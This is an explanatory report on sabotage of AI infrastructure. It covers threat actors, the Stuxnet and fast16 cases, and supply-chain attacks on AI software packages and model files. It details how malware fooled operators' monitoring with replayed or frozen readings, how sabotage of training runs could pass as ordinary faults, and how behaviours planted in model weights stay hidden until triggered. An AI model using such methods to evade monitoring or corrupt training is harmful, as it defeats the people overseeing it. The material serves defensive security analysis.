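# Sabotage of AI Infrastructure: Supply-Chain Attacks, Insiders and Physical Attacks on Data Centres

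## What AI systems depend on and how sabotage can harm them

Sabotage of AI infrastructure is deliberate damage to what an AI system depends on, meant to stop, slow or corrupt a rival's work. The targets range from training data and software updates to chips, power lines and the people who hold the passwords. Governments have begun to treat AI as a source of economic and military strength, which gives their rivals a reason to weaken it. Clancy and Naugle (2026), who model how nations compete over AI in *AI Sovereignty*, write that many of the risks they discuss were hypothetical when they began work in January 2026. By March, Iranian drones had hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

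### What a frontier model needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Building one from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

Developers start by gathering an immense number of examples, many from the internet. They clean the examples and feed them to the model, which learns patterns from them, but they cannot check each one. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US research programme on hidden behaviours planted in AI models, says it is impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and third-party models used in modern AI development.

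AI systems also depend on code. This includes the developer's own training programs and the many libraries, drivers and operating systems they rely on, which other people wrote and keep updating. Running the code on the data produces the weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the model's network acts on the next. The weights hold what the model has learned, and they are stored as a large file that someone with the right access can copy, alter or delete.

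The calculations run on accelerators, which are chips (usually GPUs) built for this kind of arithmetic. By Clancy and Naugle's figures, one standard cabinet holds 32 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, so a job on 100,000 chips fills more than 3,000 cabinets, all connected by a fast network. Servers and switches also contain firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device. Some data-centre components come from China. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes that dependence as a persistent opening for supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through a product, update or component it trusts.

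According to Clancy and Naugle, racks for training draw 100 kilowatts or more each, compared with 15 to 30 for racks that answer users. Training racks are so dense that they need liquid cooling. Older data centres may have neither the wiring nor the plumbing for them, so a company that loses a building can't count on moving into any other that is vacant.

Staff design the training runs, replace broken parts and hold the access rights to everything else. Clancy and Naugle treat skilled people as a resource that a country can create only slowly and at high cost. Like chips or water, they are therefore something a rival might try to take away.

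Much of this equipment is now at a few very large sites. Epoch AI, a research organisation that works from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the computing hardware at the largest site it tracks could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so anything from 740 to 1,450 megawatts is plausible. Cooling and other overheads add about a fifth at peak. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

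### Training a model and serving it

How much the loss of a data centre harms its owner depends on whether its machines are training a model or running a finished one.

Pre-training, the most computationally intensive stage of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerator chips. In the usual synchronous design, each group of chips processes its share of the data, then all the groups pool their results, adjust the model's weights and begin the next step together. No chip can continue until the slowest has finished. *SHIFT* (2025), a paper on network faults, explains that the failure of a single accelerator, network card or cable can therefore stall the entire job. Engineers limit the damage by saving checkpoints, copies of the run's state from which it can restart, but they still lose the work done since the last one.

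Large training runs can lose much of their time to failures even without an attacker. Engineers at Meta and elsewhere report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) that fully synchronous training on roughly 100,000 GPUs spent only 44% of its time on effective work. They changed the design so that a failure stops only one group of machines while the others keep working. This cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised the effective share to 80%. A job that needs 100 days of uninterrupted computing would take about 227 days at 44% and 125 days at 80%.

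Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer users' requests. The operator runs several identical copies of the model, called replicas, at once. When one fails, its unfinished requests go back into the queue and new requests go to the other replicas. Operators keep spare accelerators to cover the minutes that a replacement takes to start, according to *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026). Replicas can also be in different places. *HACO* (2026) documents platforms, including Amazon's Bedrock, that already route requests across several cloud regions.

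A service spread over four regions that loses one of them has less capacity, and its users may see delays, but a training run housed in one building stops if that building is lost. Even if the run's checkpoints survive elsewhere, the owner has to find another cluster with the right size and network before it can resume. This difference may be shrinking. Newer "reasoning" models spend much more computation on each answer, and Clancy and Naugle think that serving AI agents is approaching the intensity of training, which could leave operators with less spare capacity to absorb a loss.

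### Sabotage, theft and the four kinds of harm

Security specialists sort attacks by what the victim loses: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems stay uncorrupted) or availability (the system works when its owner needs it). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this scheme to AI. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, planting a hidden behaviour in the model breaches integrity, and knocking out a data centre breaches availability. Sabotage covers attacks on integrity and availability. Espionage and theft leave the victim's system running, which is usually what a spy wants.

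The same break-in can serve both espionage and sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) set out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the claim that rivals will deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Its list of a state's options starts with espionage, because a saboteur needs to know what to hit. Next comes covert sabotage, modelled on Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, and then open attack. A defender who finds an intruder in the network can't tell from the intrusion alone whether the intruder means to stop at espionage or go on to sabotage or open attack.

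The most obvious way to harm an AI system is to stop it from running. If the power fails or a fire destroys the building, the owner knows at once and can start repairs. Banerjee and Aarne consider availability well protected already, since companies lose revenue and customers during outages. That argument is reasonable for ordinary breakdowns but much less convincing for drone attacks, because the risk of losing customers doesn't lead cloud companies to buy air defences.

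An attacker can also slow training while everything appears to be running. Banerjee and Aarne exclude bugs and inefficiencies in training systems from their study, but call such attacks "quite plausible" in an intense arms race between the United States and China. These attacks could cause long delays. In the figures for the 100,000-GPU runs, reliability alone made the difference between four months and seven and a half. A victim might be slow to suspect sabotage because large runs often stall by themselves.

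Corruption damages the resulting model. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between model sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker's purposes. They expect developers to catch model sabotage fairly easily, because a weaker model scores worse on tests. Crude tampering with the weights is also noticeable as a sudden jump in error compared with the logged checkpoints. A planted behaviour is harder to find, because it can stay inactive through normal testing until a particular trigger appears.

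The remaining harm is distrust, where the owner stops using something that works. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate it with an invented case set in 2028. Foreign operatives poison a coding model that then writes nearly all new software at American companies, and the developer doesn't find out for nine months. By then nobody can separate safe code from poisoned code, so government and industry throw away and rewrite years of it, though most would have been sound. The case isn't evidence of how likely such an attack is, but the mechanism has a loose precedent. An article in Small Wars Journal recalls the Patriot-Tornado friendly-fire incident of 2003, which caused friction that the United States and Britain needed months to resolve. It argues that a similar accident involving AI would make allies stop trusting AI-assisted work altogether. The 2003 incident was one battery's error, with no saboteur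 involved. An attacker who wants to create distrust might need to do very little damage, or only to make a believable claim of having done some. The defence is provenance, a verifiable record of where data, code and weights came from and who changed them.

### Whether an advantage held in software is fragile

Every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same flaws. The provider's updates also go to every copy. A country whose lead in AI depends on a handful of models could therefore lose a great deal to one well-placed flaw or bad update, whereas an enemy attacking its tanks would have to find and destroy them individually.

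Geer and colleagues argued in 2003 that a single exploit can bring down a network of computers running identical software. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) try to measure the same weakness across AI models. They look for k, the smallest number of distinct malicious inputs that together break a chosen share of a pool of M models, and divide it by M. Suppose the pool has 20 models and the chosen share is 85%, or 17 models. If each of the 17 needs its own attack, the score is 17/20, or 0.85. If two inputs break all 17, the score is 2/20, or 0.1, and the pool is close to a monoculture even though its models may look quite different.

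Distillation, the common practice of training one model on another's answers, lowered the score in their experiments. They trained 20 varied classifiers of handwritten digits on one teacher's labels. The number of distinct attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell substantially, but the usual measure, the success rate of attacks on each model individually, did not reveal the change. Pools of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from Claude Opus were also less robust than their parent pools. This is decent evidence that related models share weaknesses, including models that different companies sell under different names. But the attacks were inputs crafted to fool a model by researchers with full access to its weights. The study did not test malicious updates, or how long a flaw survives once the model's owner knows about it.

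Schneier on Security's *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems* points out that many military systems contain the same foreign chips and code as commercial ones, and so have much the same weaknesses. A War on the Rocks article adds that forces built around software risk creating single points of failure, because they depend on network connections that an enemy will try to cut.

A good copy of software costs almost nothing to keep. After the drone strikes in the Gulf, Amazon's cloud division concluded that it could not restore access to data held only at two of the damaged facilities, but most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Connor Martin reports this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026) and notes that the buildings, by contrast, are immobile, expensive and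 slow to construct. Chips can be even harder to replace. Ukrainian drones hit sites of the Russian company Yandex that housed supercomputers running on American-designed accelerators, which Russia will struggle to replace at any price.

On this view, the fragile parts of an AI programme are its buildings and chips. There is good reason to think so, but the view depends on two conditions. First, a restored model needs hardware to run on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of how AI risks arise, notes that a trained model can be reused without repeating its training, though each running copy still takes computation, memory and energy. Second, the backup must predate the damage, and the owner must know that it does. If poisoned data entered a training run in its first week, every later checkpoint may carry the effects, and restoring one of them would bring those effects back.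 Damage to software probably spreads further than damage to a building and usually ends sooner, unless it goes unnoticed for long enough to get into the backups.

### Who would do it

Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers on the integrity of AI systems. States have the money, the teams and stocks of software flaws that are not publicly known, and sabotage is best suited to their aim of holding back a rival. They are held back by the risk that the victim will identify them and retaliate, and by reluctance to use up a rare flaw on a minor target. Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to invest heavily in sabotaging models yet, because AI is not yet central to weapons development, but they expect that to change. The drone strikes on data centres only partly fit this account, because states carried them out during wars they were fighting for other reasons.

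Criminals want money, and corrupting a model earns them little. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a gang could bias the models traders consult and bet on the result, but they consider the scheme too difficult for the likely profit. Stealing weights or encrypting a company's files for ransom is simpler. Ransomware does stop work, but criminals have a motive to keep the damage reversible because victims pay to get their files back.

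Activists want to halt construction or draw attention, so their natural targets are the building and its power supply. There is little evidence about them. *When the Cloud Becomes a Physical Target*, an article in the trade publication Security On Screen, reports a finding by the Soufan Center, a research group, that online discussion and planning of data-centre sabotage is rising, with ideological, environmental and geopolitical motives. Clancy and Naugle observe that local resentment of data centres is growing and that a foreign state could deliberately amplify it. People in the industry are more worried than they were. In a survey cited in American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40% in 2024. These figures measure concern and are a poor guide to how many attacks to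 expect or from whom.

An aggrieved employee with no budget may still do more harm than an outsider, because they already have access and know what the company monitors. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, deterred mainly by the prospect of prison. They worry about executives, who can override security controls, and about junior engineers, who work directly on the training systems. A foreign intelligence service can also recruit, bribe or coerce an employee who would never have acted alone, combining a state's patience with an insider's access. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* treats capable states and sophisticated insiders as the main threats.

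## Stuxnet and what it shows about covert sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses Stuxnet as its model for the covert sabotage of AI projects. Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The journalist Kim Zetter, in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, attributes it to the United States and Israel. Analysts have taken the code apart and know a great deal about how it worked, but much less about how far it set Iran back.

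### How Stuxnet damaged centrifuges

Natanz enriched uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges whose rotors turned about a thousand times a second. Iran's model, the IR-1, was an obsolete European design that broke often. Ralph Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that Iran compensated by building new centrifuges faster than the old ones failed and by installing a protection system that closed the valves around any machine that began to vibrate. The other centrifuges in the group, called a cascade, kept running while engineers replaced the broken one. If several machines in the same part of a cascade shut down together, the gas pressure rose and an exhaust valve let out the excess.

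The earliest known version of Stuxnet used this protection system against the plant. It infected the controllers, the small industrial computers that operated the valves and read the pressure sensors. It then did nothing until the plant had settled into steady running, which could take about 30 days, according to McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues in *Stuxnet 0.5*. Then it closed valves so that gas kept entering the centrifuges but could not leave, and it kept the exhaust valves shut. The rising pressure strained the rotors.

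Operators saw normal readings because the malware sat between the sensors and the plant's control program. Before each attack it recorded 21 seconds of ordinary readings, and during the attack it played them back in a loop. The false readings went to the control program, the control-room screens and any software alarms. Langner published this finding in November 2010. The security company Symantec verified it in the February 2011 edition of its own analysis, according to The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011).

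In 2009 the attackers switched to manipulating the speed of the centrifuge rotors. The new version of Stuxnet sped them up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up to speed, which took 50 minutes. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds, and the vibration can break it each time.

According to Langner, this version suspended the plant's own control program, so the speed stored in the controller's memory stopped updating. Contrary to a common belief, it did not replay recorded readings. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so operators expected to see a constant number. Staff in the centrifuge hall might still have heard the machines slow down if they had taken off their ear protection.

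Langner thinks Stuxnet's pressure attack, left to run, would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges for each infected controller, but that Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. The malware instead monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped early, so that strained rotors would fail some time later, among others that failed anyway. This limits covert sabotage, because the more damage an attacker does at once, the sooner the victim starts looking for an attacker.

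### How it reached an isolated plant

The computers that programmed the controllers probably had no internet connection. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* suggests that the attackers went through a contractor or insider, who may not have known it, and that the malware came in on a removable drive. The dossier labels this scenario speculation. It is more believable because the earliest version of Stuxnet spread only through project files for the plant's brand of controller, so somebody had to carry or send such a file to the right machine.

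Zetter writes that a Dutch mole installed Stuxnet on machines in Iran in the autumn of 2007. In 2019 she and the Dutch journalist Huib Modderkolk reported, from unnamed intelligence sources, that the Dutch intelligence service recruited the man at the request of the CIA and Mossad. The date fits the technical evidence, since somebody submitted a copy of the early version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. The 2019 report described the man as an Iranian engineer, but in 2024 Modderkolk's newspaper, *de Volkskrant*, identified a Dutch one. It is reasonable to believe that a person with access brought in the early version. The Dutch role is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources.

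The 2009 version could spread by itself through local networks and USB drives. Langner infers that the attackers may have lost their direct access and needed another way in. Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. By late September 2010, it had counted about 100,000 infected computers worldwide, about 60% of them in Iran.

This reach exposed the operation. A little-known Belarusian antivirus company came across the worm in June 2010. The new version used several previously unknown flaws in Windows, so any competent analyst could tell that it was no ordinary virus. Langner thinks that without the new version, the earlier, quieter one might never have been discovered.

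### How much it delayed Iran

Stuxnet is usually said to have damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. That figure comes from the physicist David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, who noticed in 2010 that Iran had replaced roughly that many at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. This was about a tenth of those installed, and they considered Stuxnet a plausible cause. David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that internal Obama administration estimates put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at 18 months to two years. Other experts he spoke to were more sceptical, since Iran's enrichment had recovered. The administration's estimate is also not independent, because the US government had helped to run the operation.

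Langner points out that no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems inspectors recorded at Natanz in 2009 could have had a different cause. McDonald and colleagues can't tell whether the pressure attack worked, but they take the later change of method as a sign that it had not fully met the attackers' goals. The IR-1's poor reliability helped to hide the attack from Iran, and it also leaves historians with no good way to separate the rotors that Stuxnet broke from those that would have broken anyway.

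Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) argues that the operation was so complex that it suited a strong state attacking a weaker one, and that it added only marginally to the strong state's power. Lindsay therefore sees Stuxnet as evidence against the popular view that cyber weapons let weak attackers hurt strong opponents with few resources. Langner disagrees about the resources needed, and thinks that attackers without a state behind them could reuse the same tactics against other industrial plants.

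Both may be right, because breaking something at a poorly defended plant is much easier than slowing a particular guarded programme for years without being discovered. A state trying to hold back a rival's AI programme has the harder task, so Lindsay's argument is more relevant to that case.

The loss of around 1,000 centrifuges is better supported than any estimate of how many months Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme. The discovery of Stuxnet also harmed the programme in a way that a count of centrifuges doesn't measure. Zetter reports that engineers lost confidence in their computers and equipment, and began to suspect sabotage whenever something went wrong.

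### Fast16 and corrupted calculations

Stuxnet falsified readings to hide physical damage. Malware called fast16, which dates from about 2005, did its damage by making programs for high-precision calculation give wrong answers. *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet*, which the security company SentinelOne published in April 2026, is the first public analysis of fast16 and describes how it altered these programs while they ran.

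Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed this a month later and identified the target. The malware interfered with two commercial engineering programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which can simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. It acted only when a simulation resembled the compression of uranium inside a nuclear weapon.

Two companies agree on what the tool did to the software, so there is little doubt about that, but its origin and victim are less certain. Albright told Zetter that the timing and the focus on uranium point to Iran as the victim, though he could not rule out North Korea or Syria. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judges that a state almost certainly built the tool, and that it was probably the US. A leaked list from the US National Security Agency supports an American or allied origin, since it includes fast16 with an instruction for the agency's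 hackers to carry on if they come across it. The listing also suggests that someone had used the tool, but SentinelOne found no public incident linked to it.

Analysts also disagree about whether fast16 came before Stuxnet. SentinelOne dates it at least five years earlier. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, rejects that timeline. Zetter considers the two tools contemporaries, because the fast16 sample carries a date of August 2005 and Stuxnet's makers registered its first internet domains that November. Her dates are persuasive and suggest parallel efforts against one nuclear programme.

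How the false results affected the engineers is an open question. Symantec's researchers and Albright told Zetter that the malware made successful tests look like failures, so engineers would waste months fixing a sound design. Albright thinks that lowering the true values by 1 to 5% would not have looked unusual on the engineers' graphs.

Symantec's written analysis is more cautious. The engineers may have seen false failures, false successes or just odd results, and an expert might have noticed that related values no longer agreed. The attackers seem to have added support for an older version of the software after supporting a newer one, which suggests that the engineers did notice something and may have blamed the program and gone back to the previous release.

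Fast16 is a closer precedent for AI sabotage than Stuxnet because it corrupted calculations, and a training run is a calculation. Stuxnet broke rotors, which Iran could count and examine. Fast16 produced wrong numbers, which a team could easily blame on its own mistakes. AI researchers decide what to build by comparing experimental results, so slightly falsified results could lead them to drop a good design without ever suspecting interference. There is no public case of this. SentinelOne calls fast16 a harbinger of sabotage against extremely expensive computing of national importance. Its examples are physics, cryptography and nuclear research, but a frontier training run also fits the description.

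According to SentinelOne, repeating the calculation on a separate system would defeat this kind of attack. Fast16 therefore copied itself across the victim's network, so that an engineer who repeated the calculation on another machine there would get the same wrong answer. For an AI developer, then, a second check is useful only if it runs on machines that an intruder in the first system can't reach. Repeating a whole frontier training run would be far too expensive, but a developer can recompute samples of it elsewhere.

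Albright believes that by 2005 Iran's weapons research had shrunk to computer simulation, so there was no physical test to contradict the false results. AI developers can test the model itself, which weakens the comparison. Banerjee and Aarne expect crude corruption to show up as poor scores, but the danger is greater for properties that tests measure badly.

### Whether an AI training cluster meets the same conditions

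Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the Natanz enrichment plant, a copy of its equipment for testing, a way to get the malware inside, and a way to cause damage that looked like ordinary equipment failure. Someone trying to sabotage an AI training cluster would need much the same.

The attackers needed exact knowledge of the plant. The early version of Stuxnet checked that the plant's layout matched the one it was written for, and Langner writes that almost any change to the configuration could have made the pressure attack useless. Iran did later change the number of centrifuges in each cascade. Collecting such knowledge can require a separate spying operation. Symantec's *W32.Duqu* (2011) describes malware that looked for design documents that could help its owners attack industrial facilities later.

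AI developers make some of this knowledge public. Meta's engineers, for example, have described how they handle failures on 100,000 GPUs, and many companies buy the same Nvidia chips. But the developers' training programs are private and constantly being rewritten, and the machines also change quickly. An attack designed for last year's system might do nothing, or cause a crash that reveals the attack.

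Fast16 shows the risk of relying on frequent system changes for protection. It carried adjustments for up to ten builds of the simulation software, which Symantec reads as a sign of a sustained operation that followed its victims' updates over years. Frequent changes force an attacker to keep gathering intelligence, but they offer little protection against one who already has a source inside.

Testing was expensive at Natanz's scale and would be more expensive for AI. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, plus testers and managers, and that they needed a replica of the plant's control equipment. Zetter reports that a trial in the United States in early 2006 proved the idea worked, and that President Bush authorised the operation once he understood it could succeed.

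Few attackers could build a spare cluster of 100,000 accelerators to practise on. But a state with its own AI industry already runs similar hardware and could learn a good deal from a smaller system, though less about how a full-sized cluster and its staff respond when something goes wrong. The need for hardware to practise on probably rules out most criminals and activists, but it is a much smaller obstacle for the countries most likely to want to delay an AI rival.

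AI developers' systems are probably easier to get into than Natanz's were, because developers depend on outside code, outside data and frequent updates, whereas a nuclear plant can isolate its control computers from outside networks. Some developers keep their most sensitive systems separate from the rest, but Natanz's computers were isolated too, and Stuxnet still reached them in a file that somebody carried in.

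The last condition is the best match. Control-room screens at Natanz showed a disabled centrifuge as a grey dot, and Langner notes that grey dots were so common that they appeared in official press photographs. Large training runs also lose so much time to genuine hardware faults that an attacker could take away another few per cent without being noticed. The developer might never establish that it had been attacked, and outsiders would find the delay as hard to measure as Iran's has been.

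The effects of sabotage would be harder to hide on a training cluster than at Natanz. Stuxnet could show operators a constant rotor speed because the real speed normally hardly changed. During training, a model's error changes from step to step and should fall over time, so a loop of old readings would soon look wrong. Engineers also watch these figures because any slowdown costs them money. But monitoring protects a developer only if the attacker can't alter the readings. At Natanz, all the monitoring depended on readings from controllers that the attackers had taken over.

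Attackers would also have less time to sabotage a training run. Development of Stuxnet had begun by late 2005, and its operators were still releasing new versions in 2010. The goal at Natanz, enriching uranium, stayed the same throughout. A pre-training run is short by comparison, and the next one may use different chips, code and data. An attack that sat idle for a month before acting, as an early version of Stuxnet could, might miss much of the run. Slow sabotage is therefore better suited to a long campaign against a developer's whole programme than to stopping one model.

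Damage to an AI training run is easier to undo because the developer can restart from a checkpoint, whereas Iran had to build a new centrifuge for every rotor that broke. Engineers who notice the corruption within an hour lose about an hour of computing plus the restart time, but if they find it after three weeks, they lose three weeks of work on every chip in the cluster and also have to work out which checkpoint they can trust.

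## Malicious software updates and dependencies

AI developers bring outside code into their systems every day, and an attacker who compromises one supplier of that code can reach everyone who uses it. Stuxnet's makers, by contrast, had to get a file into one isolated plant.

### How one compromised supplier reaches many victims

Companies usually install software updates without examining them, because they trust the maker and because old versions may have known flaws. Developers similarly trust open-source packages, which are free pieces of code that other programs rely on. They download these packages from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python, the main language of AI research. One package often brings in dozens of others that the developer has never heard of.

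A supply-chain attack takes advantage of this trust. The attacker gains control over software the supplier publishes, perhaps by stealing a password, breaking into the machines that build it or joining the project as a contributor. They add malicious code to a release, and customers' machines install it automatically because it comes from the expected source and often has a valid signature. The attacker can then read files, steal passwords or wipe disks. Firmware updates can carry malicious code too.

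The best-known case of espionage by this route is the compromise of SolarWinds, which sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders got into the system that built Orion and made it insert hidden code into new versions, which SolarWinds signed and sent out from March 2020. About 18,000 customers installed an affected update, but the intruders spied on only a small fraction of them, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies by the White House's count. Nobody found the code until December, when the security company FireEye traced a theft of its own tools to Orion. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. There is no public evidence that the intruders damaged anything, although their access would have allowed it.

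The NotPetya attackers used a software supplier to destroy its customers' data. The US and British governments attribute the attack to Russian military intelligence. By April 2017 the attackers controlled updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used to file taxes. On 27 June they used that access to release malware that spread by itself through each victim's network and made the computers unusable. The malware displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the files. Victims noticed the attack immediately, and investigators traced it to M.E.Doc within days.

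The malware also reached multinationals with offices in Ukraine, and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. A state that wants to slow one AI rival would have to worry about this kind of spread, because the rival's suppliers also serve the attacker's allies and often its own companies. The SolarWinds intruders avoided this problem by choosing their victims individually after the update had gone out.

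The XZ Utils attack took more than two years to prepare. XZ Utils is a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, the operating system that AI clusters normally run. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began submitting useful fixes. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, and in February 2024 released a version with a back door that would have let the attackers run commands on other people's machines.

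Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door about five weeks later, after noticing that logins on a test machine took half a second longer than they should. It had reached only pre-release versions of a few Linux distributions, and there are no known victims. Jia Tan's identity is still unknown, though the patience and skill involved suggest a state was behind the attack. It is also unknown whether the aim was theft or sabotage.

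### Attacks on software that AI developers share

An early supply-chain attack affected PyTorch, the framework in which most AI researchers write their models. In late December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name as one of PyTorch's own components. People who installed PyTorch-nightly, the daily test version, received the malicious package, which stole login keys and other files from Linux machines. Someone who claimed responsibility called it security research. The attack did not affect PyTorch's stable version.

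In December 2024, attackers published malicious releases of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, through the project's own release system. The code stole computing power from victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency.

Model files can carry malicious code too. Anyone can upload a trained model to sites such as Hugging Face, and one common file format can run code as soon as a user opens the file. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, some of which gave an outsider control of the user's machine. A newer format, safetensors, stores only numbers, so opening the file does not run code. It does not protect users against behaviour that an attacker has planted in the weights.

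The attacks of 2025 and 2026 reached further into the AI industry. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes an application's requests to models from many companies, so it handles its users' keys to those services. In March 2026 attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws, and used it to obtain the token needed to publish LiteLLM releases. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. Automated systems fetching the package repeatedly probably made many of those downloads, so there were likely fewer victims.

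The malware stole passwords and keys. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, it was discovered because a bug made it start copies of itself until a developer's machine ran out of memory. Better-written malware might have gone undetected for much longer.

The Shai-Hulud worm steals credentials from developers who install an infected software package, then uses them to publish infected versions of those developers' own packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported more than 500 compromised packages in September 2025. A new version, also built for theft, hit almost 500 that November, according to NCSC NZ's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025).

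A variant, Mini Shai-Hulud, reached leading AI developers in May 2026. That month, the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that they also compromised packages from the French model developer Mistral AI and from Guardrails AI.

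At OpenAI, the malware got onto two employees' devices and stole a small number of credentials from code repositories those employees could open. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company found no altered software and no misuse of the certificates, but replaced them anyway, so everyone using its Mac apps had to update.

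It was the second replacement in about two months. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) reports that a North Korean group compromised Axios, another widely used package, on 31 March, and that the system OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded the compromised package. The article also reports that TeamPCP, the group behind Mini Shai-Hulud, threatened to leak about 5 gigabytes of Mistral's internal source code and asked $25,000 for it. The May campaign's aims were theft and extortion. Grafana Labs was another victim, and its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that outside investigators found no sign of tampering with the code it delivers to users.

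In October, attackers compromised the development kit for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. Researchers spotted the malicious release about 11 minutes after it appeared. It was another piece of credential-stealing malware, but under some circumstances, revoking a stolen token could trigger code designed to wipe the victim's files, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). This threat helps attackers keep their access by making victims hesitate to revoke stolen tokens.

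Attackers compromised LiteLLM again that month. In May its developers had accidentally published the master key to a system they used for running AI agents. They noticed quickly and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an attacker used the key on 10 October to obtain a token with full control of the organisation's code. On 21 October the attacker released a malicious version of LiteLLM, which PyPI blocked an hour and 43 minutes later. The malicious version stole credentials and, according to LiteLLM, loaded tools for running code remotely. The demonstrated aim was theft, but a saboteur could also use such tools.

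Theft dominates this record partly because it is profitable. Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* cites the security group Unit 42, which found thieves reselling access to AI models that their victims were paying for. Some companies lost millions of dollars before they noticed. The record is also skewed towards attacks that somebody detected. Criminals who infect thousands of machines attract attention, but a state seeking access to one AI developer could remain undetected for months, as the SolarWinds intruders did.

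The stolen credentials could also make later sabotage easier, since the right ones would let an intruder delete a developer's code or corrupt its training data. Removing the malicious package doesn't disable the stolen credentials, and Business Standard quotes another security company, CloudSEK, as warning that they can remain usable for weeks or months.

### How fast a bad update spreads and how long repair takes

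No AI developer has publicly reported an update that disabled its computers, so the best evidence of what one might do comes from an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected about 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the world's total. The disruption was disproportionate because airlines, hospitals and banks used Falcon. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

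The faulty file made each machine crash again whenever it restarted, so many could not download the fix and technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike said more than 97% of its Windows sensors were running again after six days, and about 99% after ten. The update had spread in a little over an hour, but cleaning up took more than a week, even though CrowdStrike knew the cause and published a fix the same day. An attacker would try to hide the cause and might also destroy data.

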